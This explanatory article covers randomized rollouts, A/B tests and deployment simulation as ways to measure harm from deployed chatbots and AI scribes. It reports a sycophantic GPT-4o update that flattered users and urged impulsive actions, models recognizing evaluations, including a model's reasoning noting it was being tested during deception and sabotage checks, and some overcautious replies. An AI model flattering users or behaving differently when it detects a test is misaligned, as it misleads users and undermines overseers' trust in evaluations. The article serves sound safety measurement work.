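# Randomized rollouts as a way to measure the safety effects of deployed AI

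## What a randomized rollout is and what it estimates

A randomized rollout is a deployment in which chance decides which people, sites or periods get an AI system, or get it first. People still waiting for the system form a comparison group, which shows what would have happened to the others without it. The method comes from randomized trials in fields such as medicine and economics. In AI safety, its purpose is to estimate a safety effect, which is the difference between the rate of a harm with the deployment and what that rate would have been without it.

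Suppose a company adds long-term memory to its chatbot, so that the chatbot can draw on earlier conversations. Users can switch the feature on or leave it off. In the month after launch, the company receives more reports of users in serious distress than in the month before, and its managers want to know whether the memory feature caused the increase.

The company is hypothetical, but people do file such reports. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) covers 185 of them, 95 from users themselves and 90 from other people, and 102 describe delusions. Collected reports like these show what can go wrong around chatbot use, but without a comparison group we can't tell from them how many people would have fallen ill anyway.

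### Two comparisons that mislead

The managers' first instinct, to compare the month after launch with the month before, could mislead them. Exams, holidays or a news story that prompts people to complain could each raise the count even if the new feature had no effect. The comparison can also make a harmful system look helpful. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, give a hypothetical example in which outcomes were already improving before an organization deployed its system. The average after launch is better than the average before, but worse than the earlier trend would have predicted. A better method, the interrupted time series, projects the earlier trend forward and compares the new outcomes with the projection. It still assumes that the trend would have continued, and it cannot separate the feature's effect from that of anything else that happened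 in the same week.

Comparing users who switched memory on with users who did not avoids the problem of timing, but the two groups probably differed beforehand. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months, and people who felt less socially connected went on to use social chatbots more. Heavier use also predicted more loneliness on a single-question measure, though not on the broader measure of connection, and the analysis was exploratory. Loneliness and chatbot use may well influence each other. If lonely people are the most likely to want a chatbot that remembers them, users who switch memory on will show more distress even if memory is harmless.

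Researchers without a randomized group can compare people with their own past. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) did so with social media posts from the year before and the year after users first disclosed talking to a companion chatbot. This method controls for fixed differences between people, but it deals less well with other changes that happen around the same time, such as when someone first tries a companion in the week a relationship ends.

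### Potential outcomes and a worked example

Statisticians use potential outcomes to describe the difficulty. Each user has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the user's state a month after launch if the company offers memory, and Y(0) is the user's state on the same date if it does not. The effect on that user is Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of the two outcomes happens, so nobody can observe the effect on an individual. A trial instead estimates the average effect across all users, which is the mean of Y(1) minus the mean of Y(0).

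Randomization makes it possible to estimate that average. Random assignment doesn't depend on loneliness, age or anything else about a user, so the two groups are alike on average, even in traits that nobody measured. Holidays and news stories affect both groups. Chance differences between the groups remain, but statisticians can calculate how large they are likely to be.

Before the random draw, the company has to state its estimand, the exact quantity it wants to estimate. Here, the estimand might be how much offering adult users memory, rather than making them wait, changes the share who score above a fixed threshold on a distress questionnaire one month after launch. The question "Does memory harm people?" is too vague because it doesn't specify which people, which harm, what period or what comparison.

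Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company picks 20,000 users, offers memory to a random 10,000 and makes the other 10,000 wait. Everyone answers the questionnaire before launch and again a month later. Before launch, 160 people in each group score above the threshold. A month later, 230 people in the group offered memory and 200 in the waiting group do. Of the 10,000 users offered memory, 6,000 switched it on. Of those 6,000, 174 score above the threshold a month after launch, compared with 56 of the 4,000 who left it off.

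| Comparison | Rates per 1,000 users | Apparent effect per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after launch, among users offered memory | 16 and 23 | 7 more |
| Non-adopters and adopters, among users offered memory | 14 and 29 | 15 more |
| Waiting group and group offered memory | 20 and 23 | 3 more |

The waiting group rose from 16 to 20 per 1,000 with no memory feature at all, so four of the seven extra cases in the first row have some other cause. The second row takes a little more work. Assume that an offer does nothing to people who ignore it. The waiting group should then contain about 4,000 people of the kind who would have left memory off, with about 56 cases among them. That leaves 144 cases among the 6,000 who would have switched it on, or 24 per 1,000. Memory therefore raised the rate among adopters from 24 to 29. The remaining gap, between 24 and 14, would have existed anyway:

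adopters' rate − non-adopters' rate = effect on adopters + gap that would exist without the feature

15 = 5 + 10

The figure in the last row, 3 per 1,000, is the intention-to-treat effect, which is the difference between the groups as assigned, whether or not people used what they were assigned. It therefore includes the 4,000 people who never used the feature. The waiting group contains the same sort of people, but nobody can identify them, so dropping them from only one group would make the two groups less comparable than the lottery made them. The intention-to-treat effect also fits the managers' decision, since they can offer memory but cannot make anyone use it.

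For safety work, a drawback of the intention-to-treat effect is that non-adopters dilute it. If only 600 of the 10,000 had switched memory on, the same harm to adopters would have produced an intention-to-treat effect of 0.3 per 1,000, which a trial of this size would almost certainly have missed. A sensible report also gives the effect on adopters and the assumption behind that estimate.

The estimate of 3 per 1,000 comes from one random draw, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 7 per 1,000. The method used to calculate the interval would capture the true effect in 95% of repetitions of the trial. This one includes a slight benefit, no effect, and a harm more than twice the estimate, so the company cannot conclude either that memory causes distress or that it is safe. With 100,000 users in each group and the same rates, the interval would run from about 1.7 to 4.3 per 1,000,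 which excludes zero.

### From staged release to randomized rollout

Many developers already release systems gradually. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the delay left time to analyse risks and to use findings from the smaller models in decisions about the larger ones. Those stages were model sizes, but here a staged release means deployment to growing groups of users, with or without randomization. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a small, selected set of deployers, because developers then have more time to notice problems and the resulting harm may be more limited.

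A staged rollout can limit harm even if early users aren't chosen at random. If a feature fails badly while 1% of users have it, the other 99% are unaffected. But the harm is harder to measure without random assignment, because selected deployers, volunteers and paying subscribers differ from everyone else. Comparing early users with late ones then has the same flaw as comparing adopters with non-adopters. Wilder and Zhou similarly distinguish a pilot test, which shows whether a system is workable and what goes wrong in practice, from a randomized trial, which can support claims about its impact.

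To turn a staged release into a randomized rollout, a company has to do four more things. It must choose the release order at random. It must keep a comparison group waiting long enough for the harm to appear, which may take months for distress linked to memory. It must collect outcomes the same way in both groups. If the memory settings come with a new "report a problem" button, or if staff read only the early users' conversations, recorded distress will rise even if actual distress does not. Finally, it must fix the analysis beforehand. An analyst who tests fifty measures of wellbeing at the usual 5% threshold should expect two or three to differ by luck alone, and can easily find reasons afterward why those were the important ones. Wilder and Zhou recommend that researchers publicly register their outcomes and methods before collecting any data.

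A randomized rollout can keep the protection of a staged release. The company can randomly choose who gets the system at each stage, or use a stepped-wedge design, in which whole groups switch to the system at randomly assigned times. However, a first stage small enough to be safe may be too small to reveal any harms except common or dramatic ones. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) proposes pilot releases as a setting for experiments on causal effects, but acknowledges that a realistic pilot exposes real people to the system.

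### Pragmatic and explanatory trials

Trialists distinguish between explanatory and pragmatic trials. An explanatory trial tests whether an intervention can produce an effect under controlled conditions, usually to learn about a mechanism. A pragmatic trial runs under ordinary conditions of use, to learn what a deployment does in practice. For example, an explanatory trial of chatbot memory might recruit volunteers, have them discuss personal matters for half an hour a day and check that memory stays on. A pragmatic trial would include all eligible users, leave the default settings alone and let people choose whether and how to use the feature. Most trials fall between the two, and most randomized rollouts are near the pragmatic end.

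The best-known trial of chatbots and wellbeing is closer to the explanatory end. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people for four weeks to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. They detected no significant effects on loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on AI or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse outcomes, but a comparison within a randomized trial is still observational if random assignment did not create the groups. As Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, the researchers did not randomize the amount of use, so the association does not show that more use caused the worse outcomes.

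Uptake is lower and behaviour more varied in a pragmatic trial than in a tightly controlled one, so it needs more people to detect the same harm among users. Even a clear result may not reveal the mechanism. If a company learns from a rollout that a memory feature raises distress, it may still need a smaller, more controlled experiment to find out which part of the feature to change.

### Three effects that are easy to confuse

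A randomized comparison can be sound and still estimate something other than what a regulator or manager wants to know. People confuse three estimands in particular.

One effect a randomized rollout can estimate is that of giving one more user access while everything else stays the same. Choosing individual users by lottery gives an estimate of this effect, provided the people around them behave much as before.

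Another is the effect of deploying the system to everyone, compared with deploying it to no one. This is the safety effect in the strict sense, and it may not equal the individual effect multiplied by the number of users, because people influence each other. Suppose users with memory confide in the chatbot and see less of their friends, some of whom are in the waiting group. Those friends' distress will rise too, so the gap between the groups will understate the harm. Statisticians call it interference when one person's assignment affects another's outcome, and one response is to randomize whole communities or workplaces.

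The last is the effect of a new version compared with the old one, which an A/B test of two product versions estimates. The memory trial above estimates this effect, since its waiting group still had a chatbot. Suppose that with no chatbot, 18 users in 1,000 would have been above the distress threshold. The old product then adds two cases per 1,000 and memory adds three more, but the trial detects only the three. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) notes that the trial by Fang and colleagues likewise cannot estimate the effect of using a chatbot compared with abstaining, because every participant had one. Testing each version only against the previous one could also miss ten updates that each add half a case per 1,000, or five cases per 1,000 in total.

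### Who has called for field evidence

Calls to study AI systems in use have multiplied since 2025, mostly on the ground that tests of a model's outputs do not capture the harms people worry about. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that by December 2023 fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the system. It draws on medicine, where a US database of adverse events helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. This example supports monitoring after release, but supports randomization only indirectly. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) goes further and lists randomization and repeated sessions among the requirements of field testing, though it envisions a simulated environment with recruited participants. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement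 of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, suggests that field tests start small and expand gradually, as drug trials do, and lists mental health among the outcomes to assess.

The other main argument concerns time. According to *Long-term Measurements* (2026), emotional risks surface after prolonged use, as conversations become more personal. Li and colleagues argue that a series of individually acceptable replies can add up to harm. They propose varying a single memory practice while keeping other features similar, which is close to the trial described above. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that differences in motivation among adopters can be mistaken for an effect of AI. Its 33 guidelines concern human performance more than harm, but the same reasoning applies to harm.

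In *From More to Better*, Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues (2026) call experiments the gold standard for evidence on how real users behave when they meet something new. The group runs experiments professionally and includes staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Netflix. They caution that not every decision needs an experiment and that studying rare outcomes takes a great many observations. They disagree among themselves about whether simulated users could replace live ones. Simulation appeals most where live testing is risky, but a biased simulation could also do the most damage there.

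## How AI companies test now: offline evaluations and A/B tests

AI companies already run randomized experiments on their users, called A/B tests. Before releasing a new version of a chatbot to everyone, a company often gives it to a small random group and compares them with people who still have the current version. Companies use these tests mainly to learn which version people prefer. They do most of their testing for harm earlier, through offline evaluations, in which staff check a model's outputs on prepared inputs without involving users.

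OpenAI described the steps of its release process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), after it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The company's later system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, show how some of those steps have changed.

### Testing before release

OpenAI's general offline evaluations cover mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and overall usefulness. Staff run the new model on a set of prompts for each area, and the company treats the scores as a proxy for how useful the model will be. These tests are easy to repeat, so staff can quickly spot a drop in coding ability. But they cover only what somebody thought to include, and they measure the text rather than its effect on readers. In Weidinger and colleagues' example of misinformation, an evaluator can check a claim's accuracy from the output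 alone, but needs a study with people to learn whether readers believe it.

Experienced staff also spend time talking to the model, in sessions that OpenAI calls "vibe checks". A good tester may notice that something is wrong before anyone has defined the problem or built a test for it. But the result is a few people's opinion, and it is not obvious how bad their impression should be to stop a launch. A tester also cannot find out in a few sessions what happens to someone who confides in the chatbot every night for two months.

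Safety evaluations carry more weight, because a bad result can block a release. In early 2025, the OpenAI tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, though staff also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. The company also measured hallucination and deception, but more to track progress than to stop launches. It checked its most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also used red teams, groups of people inside and outside the company who attack a model to find its weaknesses.

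OpenAI later added tests for users who aren't attacking the model but may become dependent on it. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced evaluations of mental health and emotional reliance in October 2025. The company now also simulates users who respond to the model's answers over a long conversation, because some problems emerge only after many exchanges.

These tests can be very sensitive to a failure that the company already knows about. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model gave an acceptable response in 25% of the mental health test conversations, and the October version in 94%. OpenAI built the test from difficult cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent normal use.

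A test made of past failures may be a poor guide to how often a new model will fail. OpenAI has tried to make testing more like ordinary use with a method called deployment simulation. Staff take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. An AI grader counts the replies that break a rule, and OpenAI uses the rate to forecast how often the model will break rules after release.

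*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compared forecasts from difficult-prompt tests and from simulated deployment with what happened after several GPT-5 releases. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The difficult-prompt tests predicted the direction correctly in seven of these cases, about as well as a coin toss, and simulation did so in 12. Simulation lost this advantage where rates had changed little. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour tracked for GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

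Simulation also reduces the problem that models can often recognize a test. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts, it labelled about 99% or more of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of simulated ones. A model may behave better when it recognizes a test, which makes a good result hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested the model for deception and sabotage, its written reasoning at the highest reasoning setting mentioned being evaluated in about half of the samples. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not strong evidence about the model either way.

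Deployment simulation also has limits. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the rarest behaviour the method could be expected to measure at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A more basic limit for measuring harm to users is that the people in the sampled conversations never see the new model's replies. Researchers can learn how often the new model would encourage a delusion, but not what the user would have done next.

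### A/B tests, release and monitoring

Most candidate models first reach real users in a small A/B test. In its 2025 account, OpenAI listed the main outcomes as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two responses shown side by side, and usage patterns. If the results are good, the company releases the model to everyone and watches for problems.

The problems a company can find at that stage depend on what it looks for. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

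After August 2025, OpenAI staff analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. This estimate of how many people may need help can guide the design of safeguards. But without a comparison group, researchers can't use it to tell how many of those people ChatGPT made ill.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT when OpenAI prepared the April update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company wanted to improve the model's personality, memory and use of feedback, among other things. Staff tested many of the changes separately before combining them, and each looked beneficial.

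In reinforcement learning, a company scores a model's responses using several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more of the kind that score well. One of OpenAI's changes was to add a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

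Hill and Valentino-DeVries reconstructed what happened next from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers produced many candidate versions and put the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores into an A/B test. Four employees said users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and thought it felt off because it was too eager to keep a conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, but OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its researchers were working on related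 problems. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

A few experts had a bad feeling about an update with good scores, and managers had to decide whether to hold it back. They released it, and OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was praising them too much. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

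The earlier version, GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged in a public post that the last couple of updates had this problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to go back further because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding. In March, before HH was released, Altman and other leaders had received a wave of strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

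After the episode, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results looked good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some releases. Volunteers in that phase may well spot a problem like this one, though they make a poor comparison group.

### What the A/B test left out

As far as the published accounts show, random assignment worked in the April 2025 test, which correctly measured which version users rated higher and returned to more often. But the test did not measure sycophancy or users' welfare, and managers took users' preference for the update as evidence that it was good for them.

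Ratings were a particularly weak check on this update because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and then used the same kind of data to judge it. If users tend to reward flattery, training on their ratings will produce a more flattering model, and an A/B test based on ratings will show an improvement. A questionnaire about users' wellbeing or a blind review of the advice they received would at least have provided separate evidence.

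Return visits are ambiguous in a different way. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson for OpenAI, told the reporters that the company tracks them because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. This is reasonable, since people do abandon products that give them bad answers. But a count of visits can't distinguish someone who returns because the chatbot helped with tax forms from someone who has stopped calling friends and talks to it all evening.

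Companies also face commercial pressure to favour the metric. In October 2025, after OpenAI had introduced a less validating model, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo included a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

A small A/B test measures engagement much more precisely than harm, even when the company wants to measure harm. Suppose, with invented group sizes, that 50,000 users get the new version and 50,000 keep the old one. If about 40% of users return on a given day, the test can estimate the difference in return rates to within about 0.6 percentage points. Suppose also that 0.07% of users on the old version show signs of a mental health crisis, and that the new version raises the rate by a fifth. The company should expect about 35 cases in one group and 42 in the other. The 95% confidence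 interval for the difference would run from roughly 10 fewer cases to 24 more, so managers would see a clear gain in engagement but an inconclusive result on harm.

OpenAI has started to measure some safety outcomes during A/B tests. For GPT-5.1, it measured how often the model gave undesired responses about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. It warned that the estimates had wide error bars because such responses were extremely rare and the tests were relatively small.

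Some of the results also disagreed with the offline scores. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the offline test of emotional reliance, but better among live users, with high statistical confidence. Both findings could be right, because the offline test uses long conversations close to a worst case, while the live measurement covers actual conversations. A model could improve in ordinary use and still get worse for the few people most at risk.

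The disagreement between simulated and live tests was larger in August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an update to ChatGPT, reports a test in which simulated users discuss self-harm. The share of the model's messages that broke safety rules rose from 3.3% for the previous version to 9.9%, a statistically significant increase. OpenAI reported no increase in undesirable responses during live experiments, and it released the update while promising to investigate the difference. The live result may be reassuring, but OpenAI gave no sample size, duration or confidence interval, so readers can't tell whether the experiments could have detected a moderate increase. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has a similar statement about live testing, also without those details. The mental health section of the GPT-6 Astra card gives only results from simulated users.

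These live measurements are clearly better than counting visits, but they all assess what the model wrote. They don't show whether users of the new version became more distressed, lost sleep or saw less of their families.

### How harm can build up between versions

Most published comparisons are between a new model and its predecessor. In 2026, for example, Anthropic compared Claude Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 on user wellbeing and child safety. It also compared Sonnet 5 with Sonnet 4.6 and reported that sycophancy had fallen markedly while excessively discouraging replies had become slightly more common. These comparisons help a company decide whether to replace one model with the next, but a long series of them can miss a harm that grows a little with each new model.

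Let p₀ be the rate of a harm under the original version, p₁ the rate after one update, and so on. Sixteen A/B tests estimate sixteen separate differences, which add up to the total change:

(p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (p₁₆ − p₁₅) = p₁₆ − p₀

Suppose each test has a standard error of s, a measure of how far chance typically moves its estimate, and the company follows the usual convention of reacting only to a difference of about 2s or more. If every update raises the harm by half of s, most of the tests will look normal and managers will have little reason to stop any single update, but after sixteen updates the harm will have risen by 8s.

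Adding the sixteen estimates together has limited value because their errors accumulate too. If the tests are independent, the standard error of the total is 4s, so a true increase of 8s would be barely distinguishable from chance. A single test of the same size that compared the latest version directly with the original would have a standard error of s, so the same increase would be unmistakable. To run that test, the company would have to keep the original version available or maintain a holdback group, a random set of users who don't receive the updates.

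Small increases in a harm can add up over successive updates because companies choose which versions to release. If flattery brings users back slightly more often, and managers keep picking the version that users return to most often, successive updates will tend to make the model more flattering. If updates were equally likely to increase or reduce a harm, many of the changes would cancel out.

Harms that take a long time to develop are even harder to detect this way. Suppose it takes three months of heavy use for someone to become dependent on a chatbot, and each A/B test lasts two weeks. People in both groups will have spent the previous months using earlier versions, so any dependence those versions caused will be about equally common in each group and will cancel out when the company subtracts one rate from the other. Similarly, because GG was already sycophantic, even a test that measured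 sycophancy would have estimated only how much more sycophantic HH was.

OpenAI's offline scores include a possible example of small declines adding up. In the OpenAI card for GPT-5.5 Instant, four successive models score 0.924, 0.908, 0.845 and 0.810 on difficult prompts about sexual content involving minors, so the failure rate rose from 7.6% to 19%. OpenAI tested only the last decline for statistical significance, and it was not significant. A reader who looked only at that comparison would have had no reason to worry. The overall decline could partly be chance, and the scores exclude additional safeguards in the product. Later versions scored above 0.9 in the August card.

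### What each method is good for

Offline evaluation is still necessary. It exposes no users to the model, which matters most for the worst risks. Nobody should use a live trial to find out whether a model will help people build a biological weapon. Offline evaluation also lets a company test the same failure repeatedly while it works on a fix. In the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the models had become somewhat worse at responding to users talking about suicide and self-harm, and said that changes to the system prompt had largely fixed the problem. Waiting for enough real cases to show both the problem and the fix would have been slow and could have hurt people.

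Offline evaluations are also cheaper, although large ones can now be expensive. Weidinger and colleagues cite a 2022 run of HELM, a broad set of benchmarks, on 30 models, which cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones. That is far more than older benchmarks that ran on a laptop required, but probably still much less than it would cost to follow thousands of people for months.

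A/B tests are also fast and cheap for a company that already records ratings and visits. They involve real users in ordinary conditions and assign each user a version at random. A company that runs them already has much of what it needs for a randomized safety rollout. It would mainly have to change the comparison group, the length of the test and the outcomes it measures, as the table shows.

| | Offline evaluation | A/B test | Randomized safety rollout |
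|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Earlier models on the same prompts | Random users who keep the current version | Random people or groups who wait for the system or keep an agreed baseline |
| Unit | A response or a simulated conversation | Usually a user | A user, or a cluster such as a clinic or region |
| Duration | No follow-up of users | Usually short | Long enough for the harm to appear, often months |
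| Outcome | Test scores, or the share of outputs that break a rule | Ratings, preferences and usage, and sometimes undesired responses | The rate of a harm among people, such as severe distress |
| Who sees the result | The company, which publishes selected scores | The company, with brief summaries in some system cards | The company, and the public if it registers and publishes the trial |
| Question answered | How does the model respond to the cases in the test? | Which version do users prefer and use more? | How much does the deployment raise or lower the rate of the harm? |

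## Ways to randomize a rollout

A company planning a randomized safety rollout has to decide how long the comparison group will wait for the system and whether it can ask people to stop using it. Those decisions largely determine which of five designs will work: parallel groups, a stepped wedge, a switchback, a long-term holdback or a randomized withdrawal.

### Parallel groups

The simplest design assigns people to groups once and keeps them there until the trial ends. The company lists everyone eligible, measures the outcome, and has a computer randomly choose who gets the system. At a date fixed in advance, it measures the outcome again and compares the groups as originally assigned. The hypothetical trial of chatbot memory used this design. A company can also randomize clinics or schools instead of individuals, so everyone in the same clinic or school gets the same assignment.

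Chance can leave small groups uneven, so researchers often restrict the randomization to keep them similar. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial of two AI scribes, programs that listen to a medical visit and draft the doctor's note. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, randomly assigned 238 physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a competitor called Nabla or usual care, balancing the groups on time spent writing notes, burnout and clinic days per week. Compared with the usual-care group, physicians offered Nabla cut their writing time by 9.5% (95% confidence interval, 1.8% to 17.2%). The estimate for DAX was a 1.7% cut, with an interval from a 9.4% cut to a 5.9% increase. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so these figures average over many visits without one.

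The trial ran from early November to early January, when holidays disrupt everyone's workload. All three groups worked through the same weeks, so the researchers did not have to estimate the holidays' effect. This is the main advantage of parallel groups over designs in which the same people switch between conditions.

The safety results were less informative. Physicians with a scribe reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", and there was one mild adverse event. These ratings cover only the scribes' notes. To learn whether scribes make medical records less accurate, researchers would also have to check the notes that physicians in the control group wrote.

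Parallel groups suit a company that can withhold the system from some people for as long as the harm takes to appear. Doing this is easy for two months but much harder for two years, especially if the product is popular and competitors offer something similar.

### Stepped wedge

In a stepped-wedge design, everyone gets the system by the end, but in random order. Brown and Lilford (2006), in *The stepped wedge trial design*, recommended it for when an organization cannot deliver an intervention to everyone at once. For example, a hospital group with one training team has to introduce an AI system a few clinics at a time anyway.

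The company divides the trial into periods and observes all the clinics without the system in the first period. At the start of each later period, the next clinic or group of clinics in a random order switches to the system and keeps it. Staff measure the outcome in every clinic in every period.

The schedule below has three clinics and four periods. The figures are invented and show harmful errors in medical records per 1,000 visits. Suppose a separate training programme is reducing errors by 2 per 1,000 each period, and the AI system adds 3 per 1,000.

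| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 20, without AI | 21, with AI | 19, with AI | 17, with AI |
| Clinic B | 20, without AI | 18, without AI | 19, with AI | 17, with AI |
| Clinic C | 20, without AI | 18, without AI | 16, without AI | 17, with AI |

Comparing the clinics within each column gives the right answer. In period 2, clinic A has 21 errors per 1,000 visits, while B and C have 18. In period 3, A and B have 19, while C has 16. The estimated effect in both periods is 3 more errors per 1,000 visits. This comparison isn't possible in periods 1 and 4 because all three clinics are in the same condition.

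Comparing each clinic's errors before and after it gets the system, along the rows, gives the wrong answer. Average errors fall from 20 to 19 at Clinic A, from 19 to 18 at B, and from 18 to 17 at C. Every clinic seems to improve by 1, although the system is making the clinics' records worse.

*Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* calls the column comparisons vertical and the row comparisons horizontal, and points out that the vertical ones preserve the randomization. Many analysts combine both in a statistical model that also estimates the trend over time. If the model misestimates the trend, its estimate of the system's effect can be wrong too. Hemming and Taljaard therefore consider the stepped wedge more prone to bias than a parallel trial, particularly when there are few clusters and they differ a lot (*Reflection on modern methods*, 2020).

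The design is also poorly suited to detecting harms that develop slowly. By the end of period 3, clinic A has used the system for two periods, and clinic C, the last control, is about to get it. A harm that takes three periods to develop would appear only after there were no control clinics left for comparison. Longer periods would help but would delay the rollout.

Whether the same people experience both conditions also matters. *Designing a stepped wedge trial* distinguishes trials that follow the same people throughout from those that keep recruiting new people for a short exposure. A patient who visits an emergency department once encounters either the old system or the new one, but the doctors there work under both, and their habits can carry over. They may also change their behaviour before the switch. *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine*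 says that clusters ideally would not know when their turn is coming, but in practice may want time to prepare. A clinic expecting an AI scribe next month might put off hiring a human one, which would make its last weeks as a control unusually bad.

### The ambient documentation trial

UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, used a stepped wedge to introduce an AI scribe made by Abridge. The 24-week trial included 66 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants at outpatient clinics in two states. The researchers randomized individual practitioners into three waves of 22, 21 and 23, and balanced specialties across the waves (Afshar and Baumann, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The waves started in weeks 1, 7 and 13 (Rethinking Clinical Trials, *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026*, 2026), so the comparison with practitioners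 still waiting for the scribe lasted 12 weeks.

The trial used questionnaires to measure its two main outcomes, burnout and professional fulfilment, on five-point scales. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that the scribe lowered the burnout score by 0.44 points (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62). Fulfilment rose by 0.14 points (interval 0.004 to 0.28).

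The second interval excludes zero, but the researchers did not count the result as statistically significant. They had split the usual 5% allowance for false positives equally between the two outcomes, so each needed a p-value below 0.025, and *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports 0.04 for fulfilment. A safety trial that tracks several harms needs a similar rule, set in advance.

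Practitioners also spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes. Work outside working hours fell by an estimated 30 minutes, but that estimate depended on a few extreme values. When the researchers excluded the top 3% of observations, it shrank to about 11 minutes and was no longer significant.

The waves were not well matched at the start. The third had an average burnout score of 2.74, compared with 2.36 and 2.33 in the others. It also waited longest, so simply comparing the waves in weeks 7 to 12 would have made the scribe look better than it was. To adjust for this, the researchers' model gave each practitioner a separate baseline. It also included an effect for each period to account for changes over time.

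No statistical model can remove the effect of expectations. Participants had to be willing to use the scribe, and they knew when they had it. Some of the fall in burnout could reflect relief at finally getting a tool they wanted, although the improvement did not noticeably fade during the trial.

The evidence about errors in the notes is weaker still. An AI grader gave a sample of 7,966 notes an average of 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy. In a separate sample, notes written with the scribe matched the final billing diagnoses better than notes written without it (6.87 versus 5.94 out of 10). But practitioners chose when to use the scribe and may have used it for simpler visits, so this comparison has the same weakness as one between adopters and non-adopters, even though the trial was randomized.

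UW Health found its most serious documentation problem in a pilot, before the trial began. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025) reports that a change to the note template cut the accuracy of diagnosis codes from 79% to 35%. Accuracy recovered after staff redesigned the template and trained users. The drop was large and sudden enough to notice without a control group. If it had happened halfway through the trial, the final estimate would have mixed the effects of the broken and repaired tools.

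### How many should start in each period

A stepped wedge usually starts equal numbers of units, such as people, clinics or regions, on the treatment at each step, and each unit keeps the treatment once it starts. Equal steps are not necessarily the most informative schedule. *Optimal Experimental Design for Staggered Rollouts* (Xiong, Athey and colleagues, 2019) works out how many units should start in each period to estimate the effect as precisely as possible.

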